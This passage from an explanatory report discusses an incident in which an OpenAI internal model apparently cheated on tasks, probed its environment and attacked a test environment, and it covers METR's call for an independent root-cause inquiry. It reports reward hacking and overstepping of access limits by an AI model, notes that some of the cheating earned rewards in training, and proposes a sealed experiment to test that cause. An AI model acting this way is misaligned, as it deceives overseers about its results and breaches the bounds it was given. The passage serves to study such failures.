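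METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an independent investigation should determine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would reliably address its causes.

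Only OpenAI has published evidence on the first of these. It found that cheating and probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that some of this behaviour earned rewards. OpenAI says the training "may have contributed", which is about as much as the evidence supports. The rising rate fits the explanation, but OpenAI has not reported training a copy without those rewards to see whether the behaviour still appears.

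OpenAI is tightening its networks, monitoring agents' reasoning, changing its training and reorganising its response to incidents, all at once. After an attack on another company, nobody would want it to introduce these measures one at a time to see which mattered. It could still test their effects separately afterwards in a sealed environment, by training one copy of a smaller model with the faulty rewards and one without, then giving both the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks. If only the first copy attacked the test environment, OpenAI would have much better evidence that the rewards were a cause of the original attack.
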